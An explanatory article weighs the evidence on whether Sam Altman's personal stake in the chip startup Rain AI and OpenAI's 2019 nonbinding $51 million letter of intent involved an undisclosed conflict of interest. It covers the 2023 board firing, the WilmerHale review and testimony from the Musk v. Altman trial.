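# Rain AI and the debate over Sam Altman's conflicts of interest after the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

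## Rain, the 2019 letter of intent and Altman's firing

Rain AI was a San Francisco startup that tried to build computer chips modelled on the brain. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, personally invested in Rain in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips. The letter became public in December 2023, when WIRED reported on it. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had fired Altman, saying he had not been open with the directors, but he got his job back within days. The board had given no public examples of this lack of openness, and critics soon suggested Rain as a possible one.

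### Rain and its investors

Rain was founded in 2017, according to the technology news site The Information, and first operated as Rain Neuromorphics. Most AI chips store data in one place and do the arithmetic in another, and moving data between the two takes time and electricity. Rain wanted to do both in the same place. Its co-founder Gordon Wilson told Reuters that the design used memristors, circuit elements that act as artificial synapses, and analogue signals instead of 1s and 0s (Lee, 2022, *Chip designer mimicking brain, backed by Sam Altman, gets $25 million funding*).

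In an early profile on the website of Y Combinator, the startup incubator, Rain described a chip made of nanowires and "spiking neurons". Data Center Dynamics reported that by December 2023 the company was working on digital chips that compute inside memory. So the chip OpenAI had in mind in 2019 probably differed somewhat from the one Rain was promising when the letter came out.

Altman "led Rain's seed round in 2018", before the company went through Y Combinator, according to *Rain Neuromorphics Raises $25M Series A to Transform AI Hardware Landscape* (2022), a Rain press release republished by Design & Reuse. A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Altman was running Y Combinator at the time, and the incubator became a Rain investor too. Epic Venture Partners, a later investor, put the seed round at $5 million in PR Newswire's *Epic Venture Partners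 Invests $8.1m in Rain AI after Accelerated Customer Demand* (2024), but said Y Combinator came before the seed money. Rain's account deserves more weight on the order of events because it was published earlier and comes from the company itself.

WIRED later reported that Rain had told investors Altman personally put more than $1 million into the round. Working out how much a $51 million order could have been worth to him would require knowing what fraction of Rain he owned, which can't be determined from his investment and the size of the round alone.

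In February 2022 Rain raised another $25 million in a round led by Prosperity7, a venture fund of the investment arm of the oil company Saudi Aramco. In its announcement Rain listed its individual backers, including Altman and Scott Gray, a research engineer at OpenAI. Rain also stated there that Altman had led its 2018 round, so 2018 is the better date for his investment. Some later accounts give 2022, perhaps because his name was on that list.

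The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, told the Saudi fund Prosperity7 to unwind its investment in Rain, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. Bloomberg published the story on 30 November 2023, days before WIRED's report, and the two have often been mentioned together since, though they have little to do with each other. CFIUS was concerned with who owned part of an American chip company, and Bloomberg's account doesn't mention OpenAI's dealings with Rain.

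Bloomberg also reported that Altman was then trying to raise billions of dollars for a new chip venture, codenamed Tigris, and had travelled to the Middle East to look for money. Its reporters could not establish whether Rain was connected to the project or whether Altman was still active in Rain.

### The 2019 letter

Under the known terms of the 2019 letter of intent, OpenAI would spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the agreement, reported that the purchase also depended on a successful pilot. OpenAI never bought any of the chips.

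Reports date the letter to 2019 but don't give the month. OpenAI (2019) listed Altman as chief executive when it announced its new for-profit arm on 11 March 2019, and Data Center Dynamics also reports that he held that post when OpenAI made the deal with Rain.

The sum in the letter was about ten times Rain's whole seed round, which would have made OpenAI a very large customer for a two-year-old company. But Rain had no chips to sell yet. It finished designing its first working prototype and sent it for manufacture only in 2021. At the end of 2023 it was telling investors that the first chips might ship in October 2024, five years after the letter. No customer had the chips yet, but The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million* relayed Rain's claim that they would have 10,000 times the energy efficiency of the graphics processors then used to train AI.

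### The firing and the directors who voted for it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was stepping down as chief executive and leaving the board. After a review, the directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered their work. The announcement gave no examples of what he had withheld or misstated, and did not mention Rain or any of his other investments.

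Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back by 22 November, less than a week after his firing (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and the economist Larry Summers. The new board promised a review of what had happened, and on 8 December Taylor said in an update to OpenAI's announcement of Altman's return that the law firm WilmerHale would conduct it.

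Six people sat on the board on the morning of the firing. Altman was one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, was another, and the others left him out of the meeting. A majority of six is four, so all four of the remaining directors had to agree. They were:

- **Ilya Sutskever**, OpenAI's chief scientist. He was a director by the end of 2017, according to tax filings collected by Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, and OpenAI (2018) named him as one in February 2018.
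- **Adam D'Angelo**, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, who joined on 24 April 2018.
- **Tasha McCauley**, a technology entrepreneur. She joined in November 2018, as Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reported from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and its leaders and that went to trial in 2026.
- **Helen Toner**, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose appointment OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September of that year.

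Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley were directors throughout 2019, so they were on the board for anything Altman told it about the Rain letter when OpenAI signed it. Toner joined two years later and could know what the board heard in 2019 only from records or colleagues.

Other board members who might know had left by 2023. OpenAI's tax filing for 2019 also named Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn; Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; and Sue Yoon, who left in November 2019, according to her LinkedIn profile. OpenAI's March 2019 announcement listed Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, instead of Yoon. That list was probably wrong, because Zilis testified that she joined in 2020, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* coverage, and the tax filings fit her account. The board at the time OpenAI signed the letter and the board that fired Altman shared only some members,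 so a claim that "the board" knew or did not know about Rain needs to specify a date.

### How the letter came out

WIRED had seen a copy of the letter, along with documents in which Rain described its business to investors. In early December 2023, the magazine reported both OpenAI's plan to buy from Rain and Altman's personal stake in the company.

The wording of the headline has caused some confusion. An early version apparently said OpenAI had "committed" to buying the chips. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm whose lawyer WIRED had interviewed, quotes the headline with the milder "agreed" in its notice *OpenAI Agreed to Buy $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup* (2023). OpenAI's statement seems to have been added to the article only in an update, so people who read it on the first day, or read a copy made then, may have seen the accusation without the reply.

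Outlets that repeated the story often made the deal sound firmer than it was. The letter of intent left OpenAI free to buy nothing, so even the word "agreed" overstated the commitment. Data Center Dynamics wrote in its headline that OpenAI had "promised" to buy, although its article correctly described a letter of intent. Business Insider's *OpenAI is paying out $51 million to a chip startup* (2023) was the least accurate, since OpenAI was not making that payment. Readers of these headlines could reasonably have believed that OpenAI was sending $51 million to a company partly owned by its chief executive.

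### Interest, influence and disclosure

People arguing about Rain often conflate three questions that require different evidence: whether Altman had a private interest in the deal, whether that interest influenced OpenAI, and whether he told the board about it.

Altman invested in Rain in 2018 and was OpenAI's chief executive when it signed the letter of intent in 2019. A conflict of interest exists when someone's private interest could affect a decision they have a duty to make on an organisation's behalf. Altman had a conflict by this definition, which does not require misconduct or payment. The letter's nonbinding terms reduced the stakes but did not eliminate them, because a startup can show a letter from a well-known customer to potential investors.

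Altman's influence on the deal is much harder to establish. The published accounts of the letter don't show who at OpenAI first proposed Rain, who judged the technology, who settled on $51 million or who signed. They also don't show whether Altman recused himself from the decision. His position gave him the means to steer the deal, which is a reason to ask whether he did but not evidence that he did.

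OpenAI also had its own reasons to be interested. In March 2019 it said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing in the coming years, so a much cheaper chip would have justified a speculative letter regardless of who owned shares in the maker. Scott Gray's investment suggests that someone at OpenAI with the right knowledge believed in Rain's design, since Epic Venture Partners described him as an expert in AI hardware. But it also means that Altman was not the only person at OpenAI with a stake in the company. Rain did not give the date of Gray's investment, so it may have come after the letter.

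Disclosure means telling the board about a private interest before it bears on a decision. It is separate from influence, because an executive can fully disclose a holding and still push the deal through, or stay out of the deal and never mention the holding. Disclosure connects Rain most directly with the firing, since the board's complaint in November 2023 was about candor.

OpenAI had conflict-of-interest rules by the time of the letter. *Schedule O* of its tax filing for 2018 stated that its chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the conflict policy every year. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI said publicly that his departure would remove "a potential future conflict", because his car company Tesla was doing more work on AI. In March 2019 it announced that directors with a financial stake in its new for-profit arm could not vote on matters where investors'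 interests and the nonprofit's mission might diverge. Because that rule covered only stakes in OpenAI itself, a director's shares in a supplier such as Rain were left to the general conflict policy and to what the director chose to tell the others.

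## The case that Rain showed a conflict of interest and a lack of candor

Critics of the 2019 letter point out that a startup's shareholders can gain from a promised order years before anyone fills it, and even if nobody ever does. This is a good answer to the obvious defence that no money changed hands, since OpenAI never bought a chip from Rain.

### How an unused letter can benefit a shareholder

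In 2019 Rain had nothing to sell yet, so investors had to value its shares by guessing how many chips it might eventually sell. OpenAI's letter gave them a figure to work from, $51 million. An investor who saw a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would go through with the purchase could count the letter as $5.1 million of expected sales, about as much as Rain had raised in its whole seed round.

Suppose the letter led investors to value Rain 10% more highly, and Altman's shares had been worth $1 million. His shares would gain $100,000 in value, and OpenAI would have paid nothing. The gain would be only on paper until he sold the shares, and he would lose it if Rain failed first. Measuring the real effect would require Rain's valuation shortly before and after the letter, and the size of Altman's holding.

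The order of events supports the critics' case, because Altman invested in 2018, before the letter, and so stood to share in any rise in Rain's value that followed it. Rain's seed round and its 2022 round together raised about $30 million, well short of the $51 million in the letter. Only the 2022 investors could say how much the letter mattered to them, if they saw it.

Rain also benefited from Altman's name and advertised him as a backer in its 2022 announcement. An outsider who knew about both the investment and the letter might have taken them for independent endorsements, one from a prominent investor and one from a leading AI laboratory. If Altman was involved in the letter, both endorsements came largely from him.

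The letter could also have helped Rain with other customers. The Decoder reported in December 2023 that Rain said it had been in talks to sell chips to Google, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and a startup in such talks would want to mention that OpenAI had already signed a letter. The talks also help Altman's case a little, because if five of the largest buyers of computing were willing to listen to Rain, OpenAI's interest needs no special explanation. But talks commit a buyer to very little, and the only evidence for these is Rain's own account.

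A nonbinding letter may even be easier to misuse than a firm order. Someone at OpenAI would presumably have examined a real $51 million purchase carefully. Staff had much less reason to object to a letter that committed the organisation to nothing, but Rain could still use it.

Critics object that a chief executive should not judge whether his own interest is too small to matter. Their objection applies even though a gain of $100,000 would be small for a man who could put more than $1 million into a single seed round, and it is hard to believe that Altman would have risked his position for it. Telling the other directors about the shares would have been easy, so if he didn't tell them, the failure would be hard to excuse.

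### How Rain became part of the argument about the firing

When the letter came out, people were still guessing at why the board had fired Altman, and the Rain deal seemed a possible explanation. DailyAI (2023) presented the deal as a sign of how entangled his investments were with his job, and added that the board had accused him of not being candid, "which some say relates to his investment activities". Data Center Dynamics more cautiously wrote only that the board had fired him over undisclosed communications issues.

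The guess was reasonable, since a chief executive might keep an interest in a supplier from the board. But the directors may have known about the letter for years before the public learned of it in December 2023. Rain had also announced Altman's stake in a press release almost two years earlier, so a director who had read the release and knew about the letter could have made the connection without Altman's help.

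The people best placed to say whether he had told them were the directors themselves.

### What the former directors said

Toner gave her first long interview about the firing in May 2024, on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). For years, she said, Altman had made it hard for the board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying to the board". She gave these examples:

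- The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund bearing the company's name.
- On several occasions he gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.
- After Toner co-wrote a research paper that he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

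The dispute over the paper came in late October 2023, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman. Toner said two executives told the board that month that they couldn't trust him, and sent screenshots and other documents as evidence. She conceded that Altman could find an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident. But after years of such incidents, she said, all four directors who fired him had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them.

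Toner did not mention Rain in the interview, and nothing she said points to it, but she said she couldn't share all her examples, so the interview doesn't rule Rain out. In a joint article in *The Economist* that month, she and McCauley questioned OpenAI's decision to keep the full findings of the WilmerHale review private.

Two years later both women testified in *Musk v. Altman* in video depositions, recorded under oath before the trial. The jury saw Toner's on 6 May 2026. She traced the firing to a conversation in which Sutskever told her he had serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial. She testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candor, rather than any single action. Her testimony makes it unlikely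 that Rain, or any other single deal, was the hidden reason for the firing.

Toner also said she was not surprised that nobody told her about ChatGPT before its launch. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quoted her as saying. She took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. Zilis, who was on the board at the time of the launch, testified that she too had major concerns about the lack of notice, and that the whole board had shared them. She and Toner agree on this point, although Zilis isn't a neutral witness, since Musk's side called her and she has children with him.

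McCauley testified a day later that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman. The Mendocino Voice (2026) listed them as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the directors. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. Lopatto (2026), also in The Verge, reported that McCauley described employees copying Altman's behaviour until there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit".

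McCauley is a more useful witness on Rain than Toner because she was a director throughout 2019. If Altman kept his stake from the board when OpenAI signed the letter, he kept it from her. Yet The Mendocino Voice's detailed account of her testimony does not mention Rain.

Sutskever was also on the board in 2019. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In the autumn of 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner), and he was questioned about it under oath in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* quotes the charge on the memo's first page, that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and sets them against one another. The complaint is about how Altman treated his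 colleagues and has no obvious connection with his investments.

The memo is weakened by its reliance on Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from her, and he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This reliance matters less for Toner and McCauley's statements that the board was uninformed, since directors know firsthand what they were told.

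No director who voted to fire Altman has named Rain in these interviews and press reports. According to the news site Sources, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial, including partial depositions of Toner and McCauley. Rain could appear somewhere in that evidence, but if a director had sworn that Altman hid his stake in Rain, Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to draw attention to it.

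The closest thing to a complaint about Rain is Zilis's testimony about Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. She said a possible deal with Helion "felt super out of left field" because the company had no product yet, as Robertson and colleagues reported. Her description would fit Rain in 2019 almost as well. Her testimony also implies that she knew about the proposed Helion deal in time to question it, and nobody has shown that the directors in 2019 had the same chance with Rain.

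### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The Startup Fund is the only one of Toner's public examples that involves something Altman owned, so it is the best available evidence on whether he told the board about his outside interests.

OpenAI launched the fund in late 2021 to invest in other AI startups. Altman once called it a "corporate venture fund", which usually means that a company owns the fund and invests its own money. But Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported from federal securities filings that Altman owned the fund, not OpenAI or its nonprofit, and that outside investors, including Microsoft, supplied money. By May 2023, these investors had committed $175 million, and the fund had backed companies such as the video editor Descript and the legal software firm Harvey.

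A venture fund's outside investors, called limited partners, put in most of the money and have little say in how it is spent. A general partner runs the fund and normally takes a share of the profits. Altman controlled the general partner's role in this fund. He had raised the money himself and made the investment decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Fortune (2024) reported that regulatory filings listed him as owning more than 75% of the fund.

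Toner charged that Altman never told the board about this, although he was "constantly" presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Her accusation about the fund is that he withheld information, which is separate from her claims that he lied. She is also a much better witness on the fund than she could be on Rain, because she was a director for most of the time that Altman controlled it. She joined the board shortly before the fund began and resigned soon after the firing in November 2023.

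OpenAI had explained the arrangement before she made the charge in public. "We wanted to get started quickly," a spokesperson told Axios in February 2024. The spokesperson said that OpenAI's structure made it easiest to put the fund in Altman's name, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. Another spokesperson, Steve Sharpe, told Fortune that Altman would receive no financial benefit from the fund. When Altman gave up the fund that spring, OpenAI repeated, in a statement quoted by Quartz, that the arrangement "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

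Altman gave a more specific reason at trial, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in The Verge's live blog. He testified that he held the general partner's position because he was the only member of the executive team without equity in OpenAI, and the tax consequences would have been bad if anyone else had taken the role. He said the arrangement was temporary and that he had never received any money from the fund.

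The tax and speed explanations are compatible, because Altman would have been the quickest choice if every other executive would have caused a tax problem. The word "temporary" is harder to accept, since he controlled the fund for more than two years. A filing dated 29 March 2024 removed him about six weeks after the Axios report, and control passed to Ian Hathaway, who had been a partner in the fund since 2021. By then the fund's gross assets exceeded $325 million, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*.

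These explanations are about money and taxes, but Toner's complaint was about what the board knew. Even if Altman earned nothing from the fund, as OpenAI says, he could still have failed to tell the board that he owned it. Altman did testify that his conflicts were fully disclosed, which would contradict Toner if he meant to include the fund. It is fair to criticize the directors for not checking, since the ownership was in public filings, but that does little to excuse Altman. Directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a company, and few would think to look up who owned a fund with the company's name on it.

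The directors also had good reason to care who controlled the fund, even if no profit came with that control. Whoever ran it could decide which startups received money under OpenAI's name. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, he was still the fund's legal owner. A board about to dismiss him would have wanted to know whether he could keep it. Axios later asked OpenAI whether he could have done so if he had stayed fired, and whether any contract would have prevented it. OpenAI did not answer, though it said it might need to re-examine its governance structure.

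### Whether the fund says anything about Rain

The critics' best argument about whether Altman disclosed his interest in Rain is indirect. A director has said publicly that Altman failed to tell the board about a large fund that he legally owned, and two directors have testified that the board could not rely on him to keep it informed. The critics can argue from this record that nobody should assume he told the 2019 board about a much smaller interest in a chip startup. They can fairly ask him or OpenAI for the minutes or email showing that he did.

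Musk's lawyers offered another example of the same alleged habit. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, suggested to Altman at trial that he had left out an indirect interest held through another company in which he had invested. This testimony is only loosely connected with what Altman told his own board, but it suggests that he tended to answer questions about his interests narrowly.

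The jury also heard from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified as an expert that it was unacceptable for Altman to fail to give the board complete and reliable information. Schizer was a paid witness for Musk, at $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events. But the principle is hard to dispute, especially at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors were supposed to keep the company to its mission.

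This gives some reason to doubt that Altman told the board about Rain, but it is far from proof that he didn't. The evidence in the two cases differs. Altman's control of the fund is documented, and he denies gaining financially from it. He also had a documented financial stake in Rain, but his part in the deal is undocumented. The fund began two years after the letter. None of the three directors who served in 2019 and later voted to fire Altman has publicly accused him of hiding his stake in Rain.

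## The case for Altman: OpenAI's response and the WilmerHale review

OpenAI responded to the Rain story by saying that the 2019 letter was nonbinding and more than four years old, and that the company had "not proceeded with next steps". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO's Reinstatement Raises Concerns Over $51 Million AI Chip Deal* named the spokesperson as Kayla Wood. In March 2024, OpenAI offered a broader defence of Altman when it summarised the WilmerHale review and reported that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not say on either occasion whether Altman had told the board in 2019 that he owned part of Rain.

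### What the statement on Rain answers

The statement refutes the most damaging version of the story, that OpenAI was paying Rain $51 million. It also makes Rain a poor explanation for the firing, because a letter unused since 2019 would be an odd reason to dismiss Altman suddenly in November 2023 unless the directors had only just learned of his stake. None of them has said that this happened.

OpenAI's inaction is weak evidence that Altman wasn't using the company to enrich himself. Although he had four years to press for a purchase, OpenAI could hardly have gone ahead with one, because Rain had no chips to deliver in those years and the purchase depended on a successful pilot.

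Rain's later history is better evidence for Altman. The Information reported that the company looked for a buyer, failed to find one and had nearly shut down by about 2025, with almost all its employees gone. OpenAI considered a deal but bought only some of Rain's patents. If Altman had been determined to protect his investment with OpenAI's money, this was the time to do it. The Information took the episode as a sign that a startup can have Altman as an investor and still get little help from OpenAI. By then, though, the press had already written about his stake in Rain, and a rescue would have looked bad. His behaviour under that scrutiny is weaker evidence about what he did in 2019, when few people were paying attention.

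The statement does not address two of the critics' points. Even a nonbinding letter could have made Rain look more valuable to investors, and the letter's age has no bearing on whether Altman told the other directors about his shares when OpenAI signed it.

OpenAI could have answered the second point by saying that the board had known. There are possible innocent explanations for why it didn't. Some of the coverage had accused OpenAI of committing to a purchase, so it was natural to reply about the purchase. Most of the directors from 2019 had left, and a spokesperson may not have known what they had been told. The new board was also about to hire lawyers to investigate Altman's firing, which gave the company a good reason to say as little as possible.

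Zilis's testimony about Helion is more useful to the defence. She criticised the proposed deal, but Local News Matters (2026) reported in its account of her testimony that Altman's and Brockman's interests in the company were disclosed. This carries some weight because Musk's side had called her. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and, as The Mendocino Voice reported, had recused himself where appropriate. If he followed the same practice in 2019, the board knew about Rain.

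Helion is an imperfect comparison, however. Altman invested $375 million in it in 2021, which would have been very hard to keep from the board. A stake of just over $1 million in a small chip startup would have been much easier to overlook or leave out. Zilis also joined the board only in 2020, after the Rain letter.

### What WilmerHale found

A special committee of OpenAI's new board commissioned the review. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents. In a joint statement quoted by O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

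WilmerHale concluded that the prior board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", had believed that removing him would ease OpenAI's management problems, and had not expected to destabilise the company. But it also found that they had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

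The last of these findings is the most helpful to Altman. Someone accused of dishonesty should normally hear the accusation and have a chance to reply, and he might have had good answers. Toner thought he could always produce an innocent explanation for a single incident, which helps explain why the directors didn't ask, but doesn't show that all of his explanations would have been false. Even some of Altman's toughest critics think the directors handled the firing badly. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the old board had not shown "a lot of transparency". He thought this had helped Altman win over investors.

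WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is more limited than it sounds. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive for many reasons but must do so for very few. A wide range of conduct would therefore justify dismissal without requiring it, and the summary leaves open where in that range Altman's conduct fell.

Altman's defenders could reply that WilmerHale can't have found a serious lie to the board, because one would surely have required his removal. That inference is fair for something like a secret stake in a large, active contract, but much less convincing for Rain. A board that learned he hadn't mentioned a small holding before OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter might well have thought it wrong and kept him anyway.

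The review also found that the announcement of 17 November 2023 "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The announcement had cited Altman's lack of candor. A cautious reading of the finding is that the directors honestly gave their real reason. Taylor described the result to reporters in much this way, saying that the board had "acted in good faith". Critics could go further and take the finding as confirmation that Altman had not been candid, but the directors could have sincerely distrusted him and still been mistaken.

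Much of the press treated the outcome as an acquittal. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), was unqualified, although the article's first sentence said only that the inquiry had cleared him of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Gerut (2024) noted in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. But she also wrote that WilmerHale had found the board should not have fired Altman, which is more than the summary supports.

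Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That board included D'Angelo, who had served in 2019 and later voted to fire Altman, but backed him after hearing the results of the review. If D'Angelo believed that Altman had concealed his interest in Rain, he evidently didn't think it serious enough to keep Altman out of the job.

### The reasons the review ruled out

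According to OpenAI's summary, the prior board did not fire Altman over concerns about:

- product safety or security
- the pace of development
- OpenAI's finances
- OpenAI's statements to investors, customers or business partners

Altman's personal investments are not on the list, and the summary mentions neither Rain nor any other company in which he held shares. "OpenAI's finances" most naturally means the company's own money. Rain might count as a business partner, but the complaint about Rain concerns what Altman told his fellow directors, and the last item covers only what OpenAI told outsiders. Gerut went too far in writing that the review had laid to rest speculation that Altman was "up to something nefarious", because the review ruled out several theories about the firing but did not address whether his investments played a part.

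The gap matters because later reporting suggests that the prior board had worried about Altman's investments. According to Business Today (2026), the Wall Street Journal found in April 2026 that directors had been uneasy about how little they knew of his startup holdings. Some who voted to remove him felt that, without proper disclosure, they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI.

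This is the most direct evidence that his investments played a part in the firing, and it makes the summary's omission of them harder to excuse. Still, the directors reportedly complained that they didn't know enough, which is a weaker charge than accusing him of hiding a particular stake. The House Oversight Committee (2026) overstated this concern in a letter to Altman about conflicts of interest, presenting it as the reason the board had asked him to step down. Toner testified that no single action led to the decision, and Marantz said on the New Yorker's radio programme that he and Farrow had found "not one smoking gun".

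### A review without a written report

When OpenAI published its summary, journalists assumed that a longer document existed. O'Brien and Hadero wrote that the company "did not release the full report". In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that there was no written report, as Tech Brew noted. Farrow discussed the decision not to put the findings in writing on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in an episode titled *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. The interview contrasted this with WilmerHale's long published reports on Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed after accounting scandals in the early 2000s.

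This fits OpenAI's own account, in which it said that the lawyers "briefed the Special Committee several times" and didn't mention a report. A company can have a good reason to prefer oral findings, since its opponents in a lawsuit may try to obtain written ones, and Musk had already sued OpenAI by the time the review ended. But the choice makes the review much less useful to anyone else, because outsiders can't check whether the lawyers asked about Rain, and directors who joined later have no full report to consult.

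The WilmerHale lawyers could have asked about Rain. Their task was to review the events around the firing, but OpenAI's summary says they also looked at "additional issues" they had identified themselves. They began work within days of WIRED's story about Rain, so they had almost certainly heard of it. They also had access to the documents and to several people who had been directors in 2019.

If WilmerHale did look into Rain, OpenAI had an obvious reason to announce a finding that Altman had told the board everything, because that would have ended an embarrassing story, and an equally obvious reason to keep quiet about a finding that he had told it nothing. The summary's omission of Rain is therefore slight evidence against Altman. It is only slight because the summary is brief and discusses no specific incident, and an old letter may simply have seemed too trivial to include.

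The directors who received the findings were not entirely detached either. Altman's return had led to the new board, and the directors would have faced another crisis if they had turned against him. O'Brien and Hadero pointed out that Taylor's startup, Sierra, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. None of this shows that the directors misreported what WilmerHale told them, but it does mean that the public has only an interested party's description of the review.

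### The stronger conflict policy

Along with the summary, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. It also said it was "strengthening" its conflict of interest policy, without explaining how.

The new board set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, according to the Journal's reporting quoted by the House Oversight Committee. But OpenAI never published the details of the committee or the policy, as Business Today also reported. In its letter of 8 May 2026, the House committee asked for a briefing on the audit committee's work and for all of OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015. The letter discusses Helion at some length but doesn't mention Rain.

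Without the text of the new rules, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they would have covered the 2019 letter. That depends on whether executives must list all their holdings or only those they consider relevant, whether the rules apply to nonbinding letters as well as contracts, and who decides when an executive has to stay out of a deal. If Altman still held his shares in Rain, OpenAI's purchase of Rain's patents was an early chance to apply the policy, and it would be useful to know whether he took part.

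The change helps both sides a little. Boards rarely strengthen a policy they think is working, so the change suggests that the old rules were too weak for a chief executive with so many investments. But weak rules also partly excuse Altman. If the old policy let him decide which holdings to disclose, he could have said nothing about Rain without breaking it.

### The new board's reply and Taylor's testimony

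In May 2024, the new board replied in *The Economist* to criticism of OpenAI that Toner and McCauley had published there. It wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman, and repeated the summary's list of reasons for his removal that WilmerHale had ruled out.

Critics replied that the board was rebutting claims Toner had not made. She had accused Altman of being dishonest with the directors, which is not on the list. The critics were largely right. Toner did say that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, but she was objecting to his misinforming the directors, and they could have made that complaint even if every product was safe. The quoted findings contain no defence of Altman's honesty with his board, which is also the unanswered question about Rain.

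Taylor addressed honesty more directly in *Musk v. Altman*, where he testified in May 2026 that Altman had been forthright with the board. His testimony is valuable evidence about Altman's later conduct, because he chaired the board and had heard WilmerHale's findings, which gave him good reason to watch for the behaviour his predecessors described. But Taylor joined in November 2023 and had no firsthand knowledge of what the directors heard in 2019. He could speak from experience only about how Altman treated the new board, and Altman had strong reasons to be careful with it after losing his job over candor.

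When Molo asked Altman under oath whether he had misled people in business, Altman first replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and when pressed said "I do not think so", according to DW. Murati, however, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Her account makes it harder to dismiss Sutskever's memo as secondhand, but it concerns safety and has no direct connection with Altman's investments.

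The advisory jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was candid with his directors, let alone what he told them about Rain.

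## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

Nobody disputes that Altman owned part of Rain when OpenAI signed the 2019 letter, or that OpenAI never bought a chip from Rain. The two sides disagree about whether the board knew of his stake, whether the tie enriched him or cost OpenAI anything, and whether Rain is typical of how he handles his investments. There is the least evidence about what the board knew.

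### Whether the board knew

No public evidence shows whether Altman told the board about his shares, whether he stayed out of the decision, or whether the board ever approved the letter. The published reporting on Rain includes no board minutes, disclosure form or recusal record from 2019.

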